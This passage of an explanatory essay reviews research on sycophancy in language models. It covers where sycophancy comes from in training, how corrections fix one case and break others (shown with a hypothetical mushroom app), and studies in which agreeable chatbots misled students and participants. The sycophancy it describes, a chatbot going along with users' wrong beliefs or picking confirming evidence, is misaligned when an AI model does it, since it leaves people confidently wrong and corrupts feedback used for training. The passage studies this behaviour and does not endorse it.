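Training on comparisons raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change over all nine rows was only about 0.3 points. In every row, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after training on comparisons. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, came from a further stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

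Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. They took 450 questions from users who had stated an opinion, and compared each model's internal state when it gave the agreeing answer with its state when it gave the other one. The average difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and pushing a model along it made its replies more sycophantic. The effect was strong in two of the models and almost absent in OLMo 3. They could then score any training example by how far it moved the model in that direction.

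On average, SFT examples and comparison examples scored about the same, though the comparisons scored somewhat higher for OLMo 3 and lower for Tülu 3. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during SFT, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from that stage. The two stages train a model in different ways, so the number of examples doesn't directly measure their influence, and the before-and-after scores are the stronger evidence.

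The study provides good evidence that comparisons weren't the main source of sycophancy in these three models. It is less conclusive about human feedback in general. As the researchers point out, much of the SFT data was written by larger models that had gone through preference training, so people's liking for agreement could have entered through that data. The comparisons also weren't all human judgements. Tülu 3's developers, for instance, built preference data from GPT-4o's ratings of answers. In all three recipes, the preferred answers scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones, which fits what Sharma and colleagues found.

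The GPT-4o episode is compatible with this result, because a model can pick up most of its sycophancy before anyone compares its answers and still pick up more from a new reward built from users' votes. Developers who cleaned up only their comparisons would probably leave most of the sycophancy in place, but thumbs-up votes still aren't safe to use as a reward.

### Corrections that fix one case and break others

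A correction that fixes one case can also make a model worse on others. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Wu, Weld and Heer studied people who adjusted a program that classified text as positive or negative by choosing which features, such as words, it could use. They found in experiments and simulations that, on average, these edits didn't improve the program and could make it worse on new text. The problem persisted across datasets, learning algorithms and training set sizes.

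Suppose a mushroom app labels a parasol mushroom "poisonous" because it has white gills. A hobbyist knows the parasol is edible, so he tells the app to ignore gill colour, and the label changes to "edible". If 30 of every 1,000 photos show parasols, he has fixed 30 mistakes. But the app also needed gill colour to recognise 50 poisonous mushrooms in the same 1,000 photos, and it now labels those edible. The app makes 20 more mistakes than before, and the new ones are far more dangerous. The hobbyist doesn't see them because the app shows him only the corrected label for his parasol.

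The rule edits in the stroke rehabilitation study could cause the same problem when the researchers applied them to every patient. In both cases, the edit would pass a test of whether the model now agrees with its editor. To see the damage, the operator has to test the edited app on photos that the hobbyist didn't choose. She could show him the result so that he learns about the 50 poisonous mushrooms before he confirms the edit.

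### Does giving feedback make people trust a model more?

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that people who gave a system feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy improved in response. In their study, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust and Impressions of Model Accuracy*, participants watched a simulated system detect objects in images, and some of them could give it feedback on its mistakes.

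The forecasting experiments on algorithm aversion seem to show the opposite, since people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. The difference may come from the tasks, because adjusting a forecast gives a person an answer she is happier with, while marking a detector's errors means she spends her time looking at errors. Willingness to use a model is also different from trust in it. In the mushroom app, a request to "help us find mistakes" might produce useful labels but leave the hobbyists with too low an opinion of the app, while a slider might please them but provide very little useful training data.

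Lower trust can be good, since a user who overestimates the mushroom app is safer if correcting it makes him more suspicious. But in Honeycutt and colleagues' experiment, trust fell whether or not the system had improved, so a change in the editors' trust was a poor guide to whether their feedback had worked.

### Novices who can't tell which chatbot helped them

People can also fail to notice that a system is harming their work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty models. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one model and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same list of the student's likely misconceptions, but the researchers instructed the sycophantic one to go along with the student's beliefs.

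Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The researchers couldn't distinguish the 5% from no improvement. The difference between the chatbots corresponds to a standardised effect of about 0.7, which is fairly large for a session of 10 to 15 minutes, although individual results varied widely.

The students asked both chatbots about the same number of questions that contained a misconception, and relied on both to a similar extent. But they spent about 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the other. One student asked about a problem that the model didn't have, received code to solve it, and spent several turns trying to get that code to run.

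In a quiz before and after each task, the students rated how confident they were in 12 statements about the faulty model. The less sycophantic chatbot made them more confident in what was true, especially where they had started out wrong. The sycophantic one brought no significant improvement. The gap between the two was much smaller for students who used chatbots often. The number of statements students got right didn't differ significantly between the chatbots, so the effect was mainly on their confidence.

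Even so, the students didn't rate the two chatbots significantly differently for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment, and 17 of the 24 described no difference related to sycophancy. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought he had done worse because he had asked uninformed questions. Training a chatbot on those three ratings would therefore have done little to make it more like the one that helped. On two other questions, students did report more improvement in the task and more alternative ideas with the less sycophantic chatbot, so asking people what they achieved may produce better feedback than asking whether they liked the help.

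The sample was small, with twenty-four students from one university, and the researchers had built the sycophantic chatbot to agree. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, ran a larger experiment that included a chatbot with its ordinary behaviour. It tests whether a similar effect appears when nobody tells the chatbot to be sycophantic, though it isn't a direct replication because the task was different.

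The 557 participants had to work out a rule from sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was simply that all three numbers are even. In each round they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another set. Its instructions varied between groups:

| How the chatbot chose the next numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
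|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Its ordinary behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot left people slightly more confident and much less likely to find the rule than random numbers did. It also did worse than contradicting numbers, but that difference is less certain because its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise them enthusiastically but not which numbers to choose. This group found the rule 11.8% of the time, so flattery by itself may matter less in this task than the choice of evidence.

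Batista and Griffiths explain how this could mislead even a rational person. Suppose she is deciding between "even numbers that go up by two", which allows 50 possible sets, and "any even numbers", which allows 5,000. If she assumes that the chatbot picks sets at random from those that fit the true rule, 8, 10, 12 is 100 times as likely under the narrower rule, so seeing it multiplies the odds of that rule by 100. But if the chatbot picked the set because it fitted her guess that the numbers go up by two, she has learned nothing about which rule is true. The set 2, 8, 14 would have ruled out her guess.

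The number game is abstract and has nothing at stake, so it's unclear how far the result extends to beliefs that people care about. The result also doesn't show that human feedback made the chatbot behave this way. Batista and Griffiths list RLHF as one possible cause, along with the chatbot's habit of following instructions and language models' tendency to continue a text consistently. They also describe two 2025 studies in which agreeable chatbots made people more certain of their views or less willing to repair a conflict. People in those studies rated the agreeable answers as better or trusted the agreeable chatbots more.

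The same thing could happen to the mushroom app's editors. If the app answers a hobbyist's wrong guess with more photos that seem to support it, he will become more confident in the guess and submit it as a correction, and the next version of the app will learn from it. The operator could check for this by testing the hobbyists, without the app's help, on photos of mushrooms identified in a laboratory, both before they start and again after a few months. If they have become more confident but no more accurate, their corrections should get no more weight than before.
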